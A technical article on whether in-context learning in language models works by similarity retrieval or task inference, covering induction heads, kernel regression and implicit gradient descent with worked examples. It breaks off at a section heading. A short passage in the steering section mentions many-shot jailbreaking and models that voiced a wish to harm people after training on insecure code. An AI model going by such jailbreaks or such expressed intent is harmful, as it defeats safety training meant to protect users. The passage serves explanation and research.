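# In-context learning as similarity retrieval or task inference, and what each means for steering language models

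## What in-context learning is, and two explanations of it

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, if a user types a few pairs of English and French words and then another English word, the model usually continues with the French for that word. The term became standard after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing those weights.

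In a footnote, Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms were meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Researchers have argued over that question ever since, and two explanations have come to represent opposite ends of the debate. One is that the model finds similar examples in the prompt and copies from them. The other is that it infers the task from the prompt and then does it.

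### Tokens, weights, activations and attention heads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works by giving every possible next token a probability. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a single token through the model. The model first turns the token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running total (the "residual stream"). After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers.

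A model's weights determine what each layer computes, and they are the same for every user and every prompt. Its activations are the numbers those layers produce as the model processes a particular text. In-context learning changes only the activations and leaves the weights fixed. Many properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers set the activation along that direction to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

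Almost everything about in-context learning turns on the attention heads, because they are the parts that move information from one token to another, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has many heads running in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a query vector, which encodes what to look for; for each earlier token it computes a key vector, which encodes what that token has to offer, and a value vector, which holds the content to pass on. The head takes the dot product of the query vector with each key vector (multiply matching entries, add up the products) and turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. Scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. It then averages the value vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's running total.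 (The query vector of an attention head has nothing to do with the query in a few-shot prompt, which is simply the new input that the model has to answer.)

Comparison by similarity, followed by a weighted average, is therefore part of the architecture. This makes the copying explanation more plausible at the outset but doesn't establish it, because dozens of layers of such averages can add up to computations that look nothing like copying. The model also has multi-layer perceptrons between the attention heads, which work on one token at a time and supply knowledge stored in the weights. A model that produces a French word absent from the prompt has to get it from the weights.

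### What a prompt does and what training does

Prompting, unlike training, leaves a model's weights unchanged. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers usually start by pre-training a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever document it receives. It can already pass for a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of a helpful one. The paper cites an early version in which the prompt placed the user's request after fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant.

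Developers no longer rely on the prompt alone. In post-training, they train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The model uses the adjusted weights in every later conversation, whatever the prompt.

A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before the user's messages, typically containing a role, some rules and perhaps a few worked examples. The model's layers process it as tokens, like any other text. Its special authority comes from training. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it wants its models to follow a chain of command, so that when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, the higher authority's instruction prevails.

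Anthropic's Claude models illustrate the difference between the two routes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Before Anthropic released the constitution, a user had coaxed Opus 4.5 into reciting a document of this kind that was not in its system prompt but had influenced its weights.

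### Two measures that people call by one name

The most familiar measure of in-context learning is accuracy after a few demonstrations. A demonstration, or shot, is an example input with its output. Brown and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts (only an instruction), one-shot prompts (one demonstration) and few-shot prompts (as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used a setup typical of later work. They gave the model ten demonstrations followed by a query, and averaged accuracy over 19 tasks.

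The other measure needs no tasks. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Loss falls as a text goes on, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that it does so roughly as a power law in the token's position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures the fall as the gap between the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. In the fully trained models of Olsson and colleagues, the gap was about 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the typical probability given to the correct token was about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

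The token-loss difference measures the effect of far more than demonstrations. By the 500th token, a text has established its subject, introduced its characters and repeated some of its phrases, all of which help prediction. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts any use of context that lowers later loss as a kind of in-context learning, including resolving a pronoun, following an instruction and responding to a role prompt, such as one that announces a masterful French translator. The definition at the head of this section is equally broad. But some of the fall in loss comes from the text itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) rests on the hypothesis that uncertainty in the next token shrinks as a power law when more of the preceding text is known. If so, even an ideal predictor would show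 a token-loss difference, and its size would depend on the kind of text.

Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference should not be treated as interchangeable measures. Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference was nearly the same, about 0.4 nats, in models of very different sizes, whereas Brown and colleagues found that few-shot performance improved dramatically with size. The same reduction in loss is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so the constant figure may hide some improvement. Yin and Steinhardt showed the difference between the measures more directly by disabling attention heads in 12 models. The heads that mattered most for few-shot accuracy had little effect on the token-loss difference, and a largely separate set of heads showed the opposite pattern. Much of the early disagreement over what drives in-context learning arose because researchers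 were measuring different things.

### Similarity retrieval and task inference

In similarity retrieval, the model compares the query with the demonstrations and copies or averages the outputs of the closest ones. In task inference, the model estimates which task, rule or character produced the demonstrations, then applies that estimate to the query.

Lampinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" and a blank. A model that only retrieved would look for the closest English entry, presumably "hello", since both are things people say on meeting or parting, and would answer "bonjour". A model that inferred the task, translation into French, would answer "au revoir", which isn't in the prompt.

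Any competent model gives "au revoir", but that doesn't settle the question, because models also copy from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues looked at the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. Partway through training, the model acquired induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. As it did, its prediction of "Potter" got worse, because it now gave "Dursley" a higher probability. For some prompts, looking back is the only sensible approach. If the demonstrations arbitrarily label dogs 1 and cats 2, the model can't work out a dog's label from any general rule.

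Defenders of retrieval also have a reply to the French example. Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads of this type match tokens that are merely similar in some internal space, and complete the pattern with something similar to what came before. If a head can copy something as abstract as "the French for this" from "bonjour", retrieval gives "au revoir" too. But the head has then copied a description of the task, which makes the retrieval explanation much like task inference. Retrieval makes a distinctive prediction only if it copies or averages the outputs themselves.

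The word "retrieving" can be confusing because it is used for both explanations. Researchers writing for the Stanford AI Lab present task inference as a form of Bayesian updating, in which the prompt helps the model "locate" a concept it acquired in pre-training, and they sometimes call this "retrieving" the concept. In their account, the model retrieves a task stored in its weights, whereas in similarity retrieval it draws its answer from the examples in the prompt.

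### Accounts of behaviour, algorithm and circuit

An explanation of a language model can describe which outputs follow from which prompts, the steps of the calculation, or the attention heads and layers that carry it out. For example, suppose two schoolchildren divide 84 by 7, one by long division and the other by repeatedly subtracting 7. Both get 12, so "returns the quotient" describes the behaviour of both children, even though they use different algorithms. A third description could cover the neurons involved.

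Surveys often list explanations from different levels side by side. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, mentions Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning as interpretations of in-context learning, and The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* adds induction heads. More than one of these can be true, since a model's answers could match those of a Bayesian reasoner while its attention heads compute weighted averages. However, matching behaviour does not establish which algorithm the model uses. The Gradient's overview relays Gabriel Poesia's caution that even if a Bayesian predictor achieves the best possible score, another model with that score is not necessarily equivalent to it.

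Kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, can be computed in two ways that give the same answer, one resembling task inference and the other similarity retrieval. The first fits a rule to the examples, with a penalty on large coefficients, and applies it to the new input. The second measures how similar the new input is to each example, corrects for the similarity of the examples to one another, and takes a weighted sum of their outputs, without producing an explicit rule. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, prove that adapting a model's parameters to the context and routing information through it implicitly both reduce to this method when the error is squared, the final prediction is linear and the features are fixed. Full language models do not meet those conditions exactly. The second computation also differs from a plain average of the nearest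 examples, because correcting for similarity among the examples allows negative weights.

A model could also use both mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz argue from the interpretability literature that language models run simple heuristics and more principled procedures in parallel. The two explanations conflict only where they predict different outputs for the same prompt, or different effects from disabling the same component.

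### A numerical example

Researchers often test theories of in-context learning on linear regression because they can check every answer by hand. Later sections use an example in which each input is a pair of numbers and each output is a single number.

| | Input | Output | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | x1 = (1, 0) | y1 = 1 | 0 |
| Demonstration 2 | x2 = (1, 1) | y2 = 0 | 1 |
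| Query | (0, 1) | unknown | |

Similarity retrieval compares the query (0, 1) with x1 and x2 and averages their outputs, 1 and 0, weighted by similarity, so its answer must be from 0 to 1. Task inference assumes a rule of the form y = a × (first number) + b × (second number), estimates a and b from the demonstrations, and applies the rule to the query, so its answer can fall outside that range.

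### Why the difference matters for steering

Suppose a developer fills a system prompt with examples of curt replies to billing questions. If the model answers by retrieval, it will reply curtly to billing questions, but a customer who asks for a birthday poem should notice little difference. If the model infers a character from the examples, the poem may be curt too, because a person who is curt about invoices is probably curt about other things. Under retrieval, then, the examples should have less influence on requests that are less like them, whereas under inference they can influence requests that have nothing in common with them on the surface. The same contrast applies to hostile prompts, including many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with demonstrations of behaviour that safety training was meant to prevent. Marks and colleagues favour the inference view and point to models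 that expressed a wish to harm people after being trained on insecure code. Because that evidence comes from changes to the weights, the prediction that examples in a prompt spread their influence in the same way needs its own tests.

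## Similarity retrieval: induction heads and weighted averages of examples

The best-understood mechanism for retrieval is the induction head, which continues a pattern by copying whatever followed the same token earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues worked out how it operates from the weights of a small model with two layers of attention heads and no multilayer perceptrons. The copying requires two heads in different layers because the later head uses information that the earlier one adds.

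### The induction circuit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, illustrates the circuit with the sequence A B C A B. The token B has occurred once before, with C after it, so the circuit should predict C. It does so in four steps:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each token to the one just before it and adds a description of that neighbour to the running total. The vector at C now includes a mark that means "preceded by B".
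2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query vector from the last token, the second B. It computes its key vectors from the marks, so the key at C encodes B.
3. The dot product of the query with the key is large at C and small elsewhere, so most of the head's attention goes to C.
4. The value vector at C encodes C itself. The head adds this to the running total at the last position, which raises the probability that the next token is C.

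The mark determines where the head attends, and the identity of C has almost no influence. The same weights therefore work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A one-layer model can't run this circuit because its keys contain information about each token but not about the one before it.

Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues found signs of one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this circuit, the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the later head shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

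### The induction score

Since the wiring varies, researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. Random tokens prevent the model from using word patterns memorised in training. Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence ("prefix matching") and to raise the probability of that token coming next ("copying").

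The usual score measures the first property. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, write it for a span of L random tokens, then a separator, then the same span again:

Score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ A(tᵢ, mᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 0, …, L − 2

Here tᵢ is the position of token i in the second copy, mᵢ₊₁ is the position of the following token in the first copy, and A(t, m) is the share of attention that the head gives to position m when processing position t. For the span A B C, the sum has two terms, which are the attention from the second A to the first B and from the second B to the first C. If those shares are 0.9 and 0.7, the score for this span is 0.8. The final score is the average over many random spans.

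A perfect induction head would score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts a random head at about 0.011 and reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models. Strong induction heads are a minority. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) used a similar score and found that only about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B reached 0.3.

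### Matching by meaning

Some induction heads also match tokens that are not identical. Olsson and colleagues gave a model with 13 billion weights a list of lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When the model had to predict a number, one head placed about 65% of its attention on the numbers of earlier lines in the same category. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different category. The same head did ordinary copying on random text.

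This fits the proposal that such heads match tokens by the similarity of their internal vectors. If earlier layers give "June" and "March" similar vectors, the head treats one month as a repeat of the other. Olsson and colleagues couldn't trace this process through the weights of a model with multilayer perceptrons.

Later work found that verbatim copying and copying by meaning rely on largely different heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that carry a whole word made of several tokens. They recorded each head's output in a prompt where a word such as "waxwing" was about to repeat, inserted that output into a prompt without the earlier occurrence, and checked whether the word's second token became more likely. The heads with the largest effect, which they call concept induction heads, tend to attend to the end of the earlier word,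 whereas token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group of heads in Llama-2-7b and asked the model to continue lists of ten words. Without the concept heads, the model was less accurate on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy English words with either group disabled. When they disabled 32 token heads and prompted the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. In the same test, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the two groups was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models they studied.

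Feucht and colleagues report that concept heads output a representation of a word's meaning that does not depend on the language. If so, when the model translates a word, another part of the model has to supply the target language, which is information about the task. Copying a word's meaning from the prompt can therefore be one step in a process that also involves task inference.

### The original evidence

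Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They examined 34 models over the course of training and measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much from context.

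Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could appear at the same time because of a common cause. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models may first learn to combine heads across layers during this window, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. To test the link, they changed the architecture so that each key vector was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's. This built in the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. Matching on the preceding token therefore seems to be enough to produce the jump, at least in small models.

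They also used ablation, disabling a component and measuring what got worse. When they removed the induction heads from small models without perceptrons, almost all of the token-loss difference disappeared. The result was harder to interpret in small models with perceptrons, where the two kinds of component interact. They did no ablations on their large models and described the evidence there as correlational.

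Crosbie and Shutova later measured how removing attention heads affected few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this to 59.7%, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers cut it only to 85.9%. Removing the top 3% brought accuracy down to 51.5%, about the level of guessing.

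In another task, the model labelled pairs of words by category, such as a fruit with an animal or a piece of furniture with a profession. Crosbie and Shutova chose the demonstrations so that the model could not solve the task by exact copying. For example, "mango monkey" never came before the query "mango shark". Removing the top 3% of induction heads still lowered ten-shot accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%. They also tried keeping those heads and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed a word of the same category (or the same label or punctuation mark). Accuracy fell to 82.2%, so a large part of the effect came from the matching.

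The pattern also held on most ordinary language tasks. For example, when Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8% of the benefit of demonstrations, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. When models recalled lists in order, removing heads with high induction scores greatly weakened the models' tendency to continue with the next item.

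These ablations show that induction heads contribute to few-shot accuracy in models of this size, but not that they contribute most. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that other mechanisms may also be at work. In all three models compared in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing heads that encode the task hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does.

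### Whether a high score shows dependence

A model could contain strong induction heads without relying on them much. To test this, Sabry and Belz tried to create such heads by changing the training text. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Some models saw only natural text, while others also saw snippets made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The repeated tokens were in the original order for some models, in reverse order for others, and a mixture of both for the rest. The chance of inserting a snippet before a piece of natural text began at 50% and fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size had the same computing budget, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

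At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, but few-shot accuracy hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text alone had the stronger early induction heads and did best on a set of 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming the next item in a series. On 14 standard benchmarks, the versions scored almost the same.

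Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the change in average accuracy on the 19 simple tasks. The table gives the results for the models with 1 billion weights.

| Training text | Change without top induction heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copies | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed copies | −12.9% | +0.7% |
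| With both | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The model trained on natural text depended most on its top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced several heads that could do the same copying, so losing a few mattered less. If so, a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model can do without induction, because the remaining heads may have taken over. The measurements are also noisy at the smallest model size, where removing random heads from the natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%. The models trained with snippets were also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so the natural text they missed may explain part of their weakness on the simple tasks.

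So an induction score alone is poor evidence of what a model depends on. *Reading Without a Reader* weakly supports this. Across its eight models, those with a higher top score tended to gain more from context, but the correlation of 0.57 was not statistically significant (p = 0.139). Disabling the perceptrons in the same layer also impaired copying about as much as disabling the top induction head, or more.

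### Kernel regression and attention

An induction head that attends to a single earlier token is a special case of a weighted average, with nearly all of the weight on one example. The general method is kernel regression. Given demonstrations with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, it predicts the output for a query x as

ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

where the kernel K is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Each demonstration's output counts in proportion to its similarity to the query.

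The attention described in the previous section, known as softmax attention, has the same structure. With query vector q, key vectors kᵢ and value vectors vᵢ, a head outputs

h = Σ vᵢ exp(q · kᵢ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ)

Softmax attention is kernel regression with K(x, xᵢ) = exp(x · xᵢ) when q is the query input x, each kᵢ is a demonstration's input xᵢ, and each vᵢ is its output yᵢ. In a real model, learned weights transform the inputs before they are compared, so training determines what counts as similar. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) formally develops the connection between attention and kernel regression for regression problems.

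In the numerical example from the previous section, the query (0, 1) has a dot product of 0 with the first demonstration, whose output is 1, and a dot product of 1 with the second, whose output is 0. The kernel values are exp(0) = 1 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so

ŷ = (1 × 1 + 0 × 2.72) / (1 + 2.72) ≈ 0.27

The second demonstration is more similar to the query, so it pulls the answer towards 0. Multiplying the dot products by 5 before taking exponentials would make the head more selective and give about 0.007, almost exactly the output of the nearest demonstration. Multiplying the dot products by 0 would ignore similarity and give the plain average, 0.5.

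None of these settings can take the answer outside the range from 0 to 1. Write wᵢ for the kernel value of demonstration i divided by the sum of all the kernel values. Since exponentials are positive, the weights wᵢ are positive, and they add up to 1. If y_min is the smallest output among the demonstrations, then

ŷ − y_min = Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − y_min) ≥ 0

because no term in the sum is negative. The same argument with the largest output gives the upper limit. By contrast, the linear rule that fits both demonstrations, the first number minus the second, predicts −1 for the query. No positive kernel can produce that answer from outputs of 1 and 0.

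The limit also applies to words. If each output word is represented as a list with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else, an average of these lists gives zero probability to any word that is not the output of some demonstration. But this limit applies to one average of the raw outputs. Other layers can transform the values before or after the averaging, so the whole model can still give an answer outside the range.

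Some designers impose the limit deliberately. In *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin replace the last layer of models for tabular data with an explicit kernel. Every prediction is then a weighted average of the labels supplied, and a user can see which rows contributed to it.

### Partial matches and imaginary counts

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that the induction circuit can itself do this kind of averaging. For sequences in which the next token's probabilities depend on the previous k tokens, they proved that a two-layer circuit can compare the latest k tokens with the k tokens before every earlier position, and give each position a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matches.

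Suppose k is 2 and the text contains "red fox ran" and "grey fox slept" before ending in "red fox". If each matching word multiplies the weight by e² (about 7.4), "ran" gets a weight of about 54.6 for two matches and "slept" gets about 7.4 for one. Ignoring positions with no match, the predicted probabilities are 0.88 for "ran" and 0.12 for "slept". As the factor per match increases, the circuit approaches exact matching, as in the textbook induction head. A smaller factor lets it use partial matches when exact ones are rare.

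Many models also place a special token at the start of every text. In the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues, attention to this token adds the same small amount to the count for every possible next token, as if the model had seen each one a few times. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the circuit adds one imaginary observation of each. If the current context has occurred twice, with A following both times, the probability of A is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, and the other two get 0.2 each. Outputs absent from the prompt therefore no longer get zero probability.

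Counting what followed earlier matches can also be a way of inferring the rule that produced the text. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of every possible rule, weighting each rule by its probability given the text so far. If the next-token probabilities for each context are drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities), the best possible prediction is the count plus a constant, divided by the total, so counting and inferring the rule are the same computation. D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained transformers matched this optimal predictor when they had a start token.

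### When Bayesian prediction approaches a weighted average

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) derived a broader result for prompts made of n independent demonstrations of one task, with a separator after each. They modeled the training text as the output of many tasks, each a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. As n grows, the Bayesian prediction for the query approaches kernel regression on the demonstrations.

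The proof has two parts. First, each demonstration is evidence about the task, so with enough of them the Bayesian predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the correct task, and its prediction is close to that task's true probabilities for the answer. Second, a suitably weighted average of the demonstrated answers converges on the same probabilities as the number of demonstrations grows.

For this to work, the separator must signal that a new example is starting, and any two tasks must differ enough to be distinguishable from the demonstrations. Even then, the match is not exact. One part of the error bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. The other part stays fixed as demonstrations are added. It depends on how far the current task's text differs statistically from the training text as a whole, so the theorem's guarantee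 is weakest for unusual tasks.

Han and colleagues also argue that a transformer can compute a weighted average more easily than it can do direct Bayesian updating. In their setting, direct updating would take a chain of matrix multiplications that gets longer with every demonstration, but a model has a fixed number of layers. Kernel regression, which computes the weighted average, needs only one attention layer once earlier layers have encoded each example.

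They looked for such averages in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads. For each head, they added up the attention it gave to the demonstrations with each label, then compared the label with the highest total to the model's answer. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best head's label matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time. On five other tasks, the label from the best head for each task matched between 63% and 84% of the time.

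These figures are weaker evidence than they may appear. They come from the best of 448 heads, mostly on tasks with only two possible answers, and Han and colleagues did not disable the heads to see whether the answers changed. Han and colleagues also list two facts that their theory does not explain. The order of the demonstrations affects the accuracy of real models, although it would not change a weighted average. Models also often do well when given random labels, although an average of such labels should be useless. In the earlier abstract, the hypothesis was that models simulate kernel regression. The journal version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2025), describes kernel regression as a perspective on models' behaviour.

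The theorem also supports literal copying less than its wording suggests. Its kernel, a dot product adjusted for correlations among the inputs, can be negative, while the exponential in softmax attention is always positive. Han and colleagues call the correspondence between the two a loose analogy. In the numerical example, applying the same adjustment, with the correlations estimated from the two demonstrations, gives them weights of −1 and 1. The prediction is −1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −1. This matches the fitted linear rule, whereas a softmax average of the two labels must lie between 0 and 1.

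Similarity retrieval and task inference are therefore not strictly opposed. Averaging examples and inferring a task can produce the same output, and *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) similarly connects attention with Bayesian averaging over possible explanations of the prompt. The two accounts can still differ when the query is far from every demonstration. They can also differ when there are few demonstrations, because a Bayesian predictor then relies more on what it learned in training.

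How far they differ also depends on the kernel. In the earlier example of a system prompt full of curt replies to billing questions, retrieval predicts an ordinary birthday poem only if the model represents a poem request as unlike a billing question. If its layers encode both mainly as messages from a customer to the same assistant, the curt examples get substantial weight for either request, and retrieval can make the poem curt too.

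## In-context learning as implicit gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A loss function measures how far a model's outputs are from the correct ones, and the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that increases this loss fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. The learning rate, η, controls the size of each step. Since 2022, several research groups have proposed that language models do something equivalent when they process demonstrations. On this view, the model's own weights stay fixed, but its layers compute the answer that a much smaller model would give after gradient descent on the demonstrations.

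### One step is a similarity-weighted sum

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), the smaller model is a linear rule. It multiplies each number in the input by a coefficient and adds the results, so with coefficients w its prediction for an input x is w · x. Its loss is the squared error on the demonstrations:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

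One step of gradient descent replaces w with

w + η Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ) xᵢ

(The paper divides the loss by the number of demonstrations. Here η absorbs that factor.) If the coefficients start at zero, the error on each demonstration is simply its output yᵢ. After one step, the prediction for a query x is therefore

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Linear attention is a simplified form of attention that omits the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights. A linear attention head set up for kernel regression, as in the previous section, computes exactly the sum above.

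So the prediction after one step of gradient descent is a similarity-weighted sum of the demonstrated outputs, which makes it closely related to kernel regression. The main difference is that the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. In the running example, the query (0, 1) has dot products of 0 and 1 with the demonstrations, whose outputs are 1 and 0. The prediction after one step is η × (1 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0, whatever the learning rate η.

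### Further steps approach the fitted rule

Von Oswald and colleagues stack more layers to take more gradient steps. In their construction, each demonstration is one token that holds both xᵢ and yᵢ. A layer updates the query's prediction and subtracts from each yᵢ the change in the rule's prediction for that demonstration. This leaves the error, so the next layer takes a similarity-weighted sum of the errors instead of the original outputs.

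With η = 0.5, the first step in the example gives the coefficients (0.5, 0). This rule predicts 0.5 for both demonstrations, so the errors are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The second step adds 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + (−0.5) × 1) = −0.25 to the prediction for the query. Further steps continue in the same direction:

| Steps | Coefficients | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.25) | −0.25 |
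| 3 | (0.625, −0.375) | −0.375 |
| 4 | (0.688, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| 10 | (0.913, −0.859) | −0.859 |
| Limit | (1, −1) | −1 |

With more steps, gradient descent converges to the rule that fits both demonstrations, which is the first number minus the second. By the second step, the prediction is outside the range from 0 to 1, so it can't be an average of the two outputs. The first step treats the demonstrations separately, as retrieval does. Later steps correct for their overlap, because the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same first number and a change made to fit one affects the prediction for the other. Taking more steps therefore moves the mechanism from retrieval towards inferring a rule.

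The number of layers is only a rough guide to how far a model has moved, because some steps achieve more than others. Progress in the example is slow because the loss curves almost seven times as sharply in one direction as in another, so a step small enough for the sharper direction makes little progress in the flatter one. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix that compensates for this difference. With the ideal matrix for these two demonstrations, a single step would reach −1. However, the ideal matrix depends on the demonstrations, and a layer with one fixed matrix has to use it for every prompt.

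### Tests on small trained models

The construction shows that attention can carry out gradient descent, but not that training would produce the necessary weights. To test whether it would, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks. Prompts usually contained ten demonstrations with inputs of ten numbers, and a new linear rule generated the outputs for each prompt. They compared the trained layer with one whose weights they had set by hand to perform one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate.

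The trained and hand-built layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Both also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than any in training, which suggests that they share a method and don't just give the same answers on familiar data. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets gave a layer that performed equally well. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for this result by showing that no in-context learner with one layer of linear attention can do better than one step of gradient descent.

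Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for uneven curvature. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises related theoretical work by Ahn and colleagues, in which a single trained layer performs one preconditioned gradient step and each layer in a stack can perform one step.

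These models differ from language models in several ways. When von Oswald and colleagues restored the softmax and the usual normalisation, the models matched gradient descent less closely. They also gave each demonstration a single token, whereas an ordinary prompt puts inputs and outputs in separate tokens. When they separated the two, a two-layer model learned to copy each output next to its input in the first layer and take one gradient step in the second. This arrangement resembles the induction circuit, and it means that two layers performed only one gradient step.

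The account is also limited to linear rules. However, if a multilayer perceptron transforms the inputs first, attention can fit a linear rule to the transformed inputs, and von Oswald and colleagues fit sine waves this way. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a similar account for classification with softmax attention. But von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning.

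### The claim about real language models

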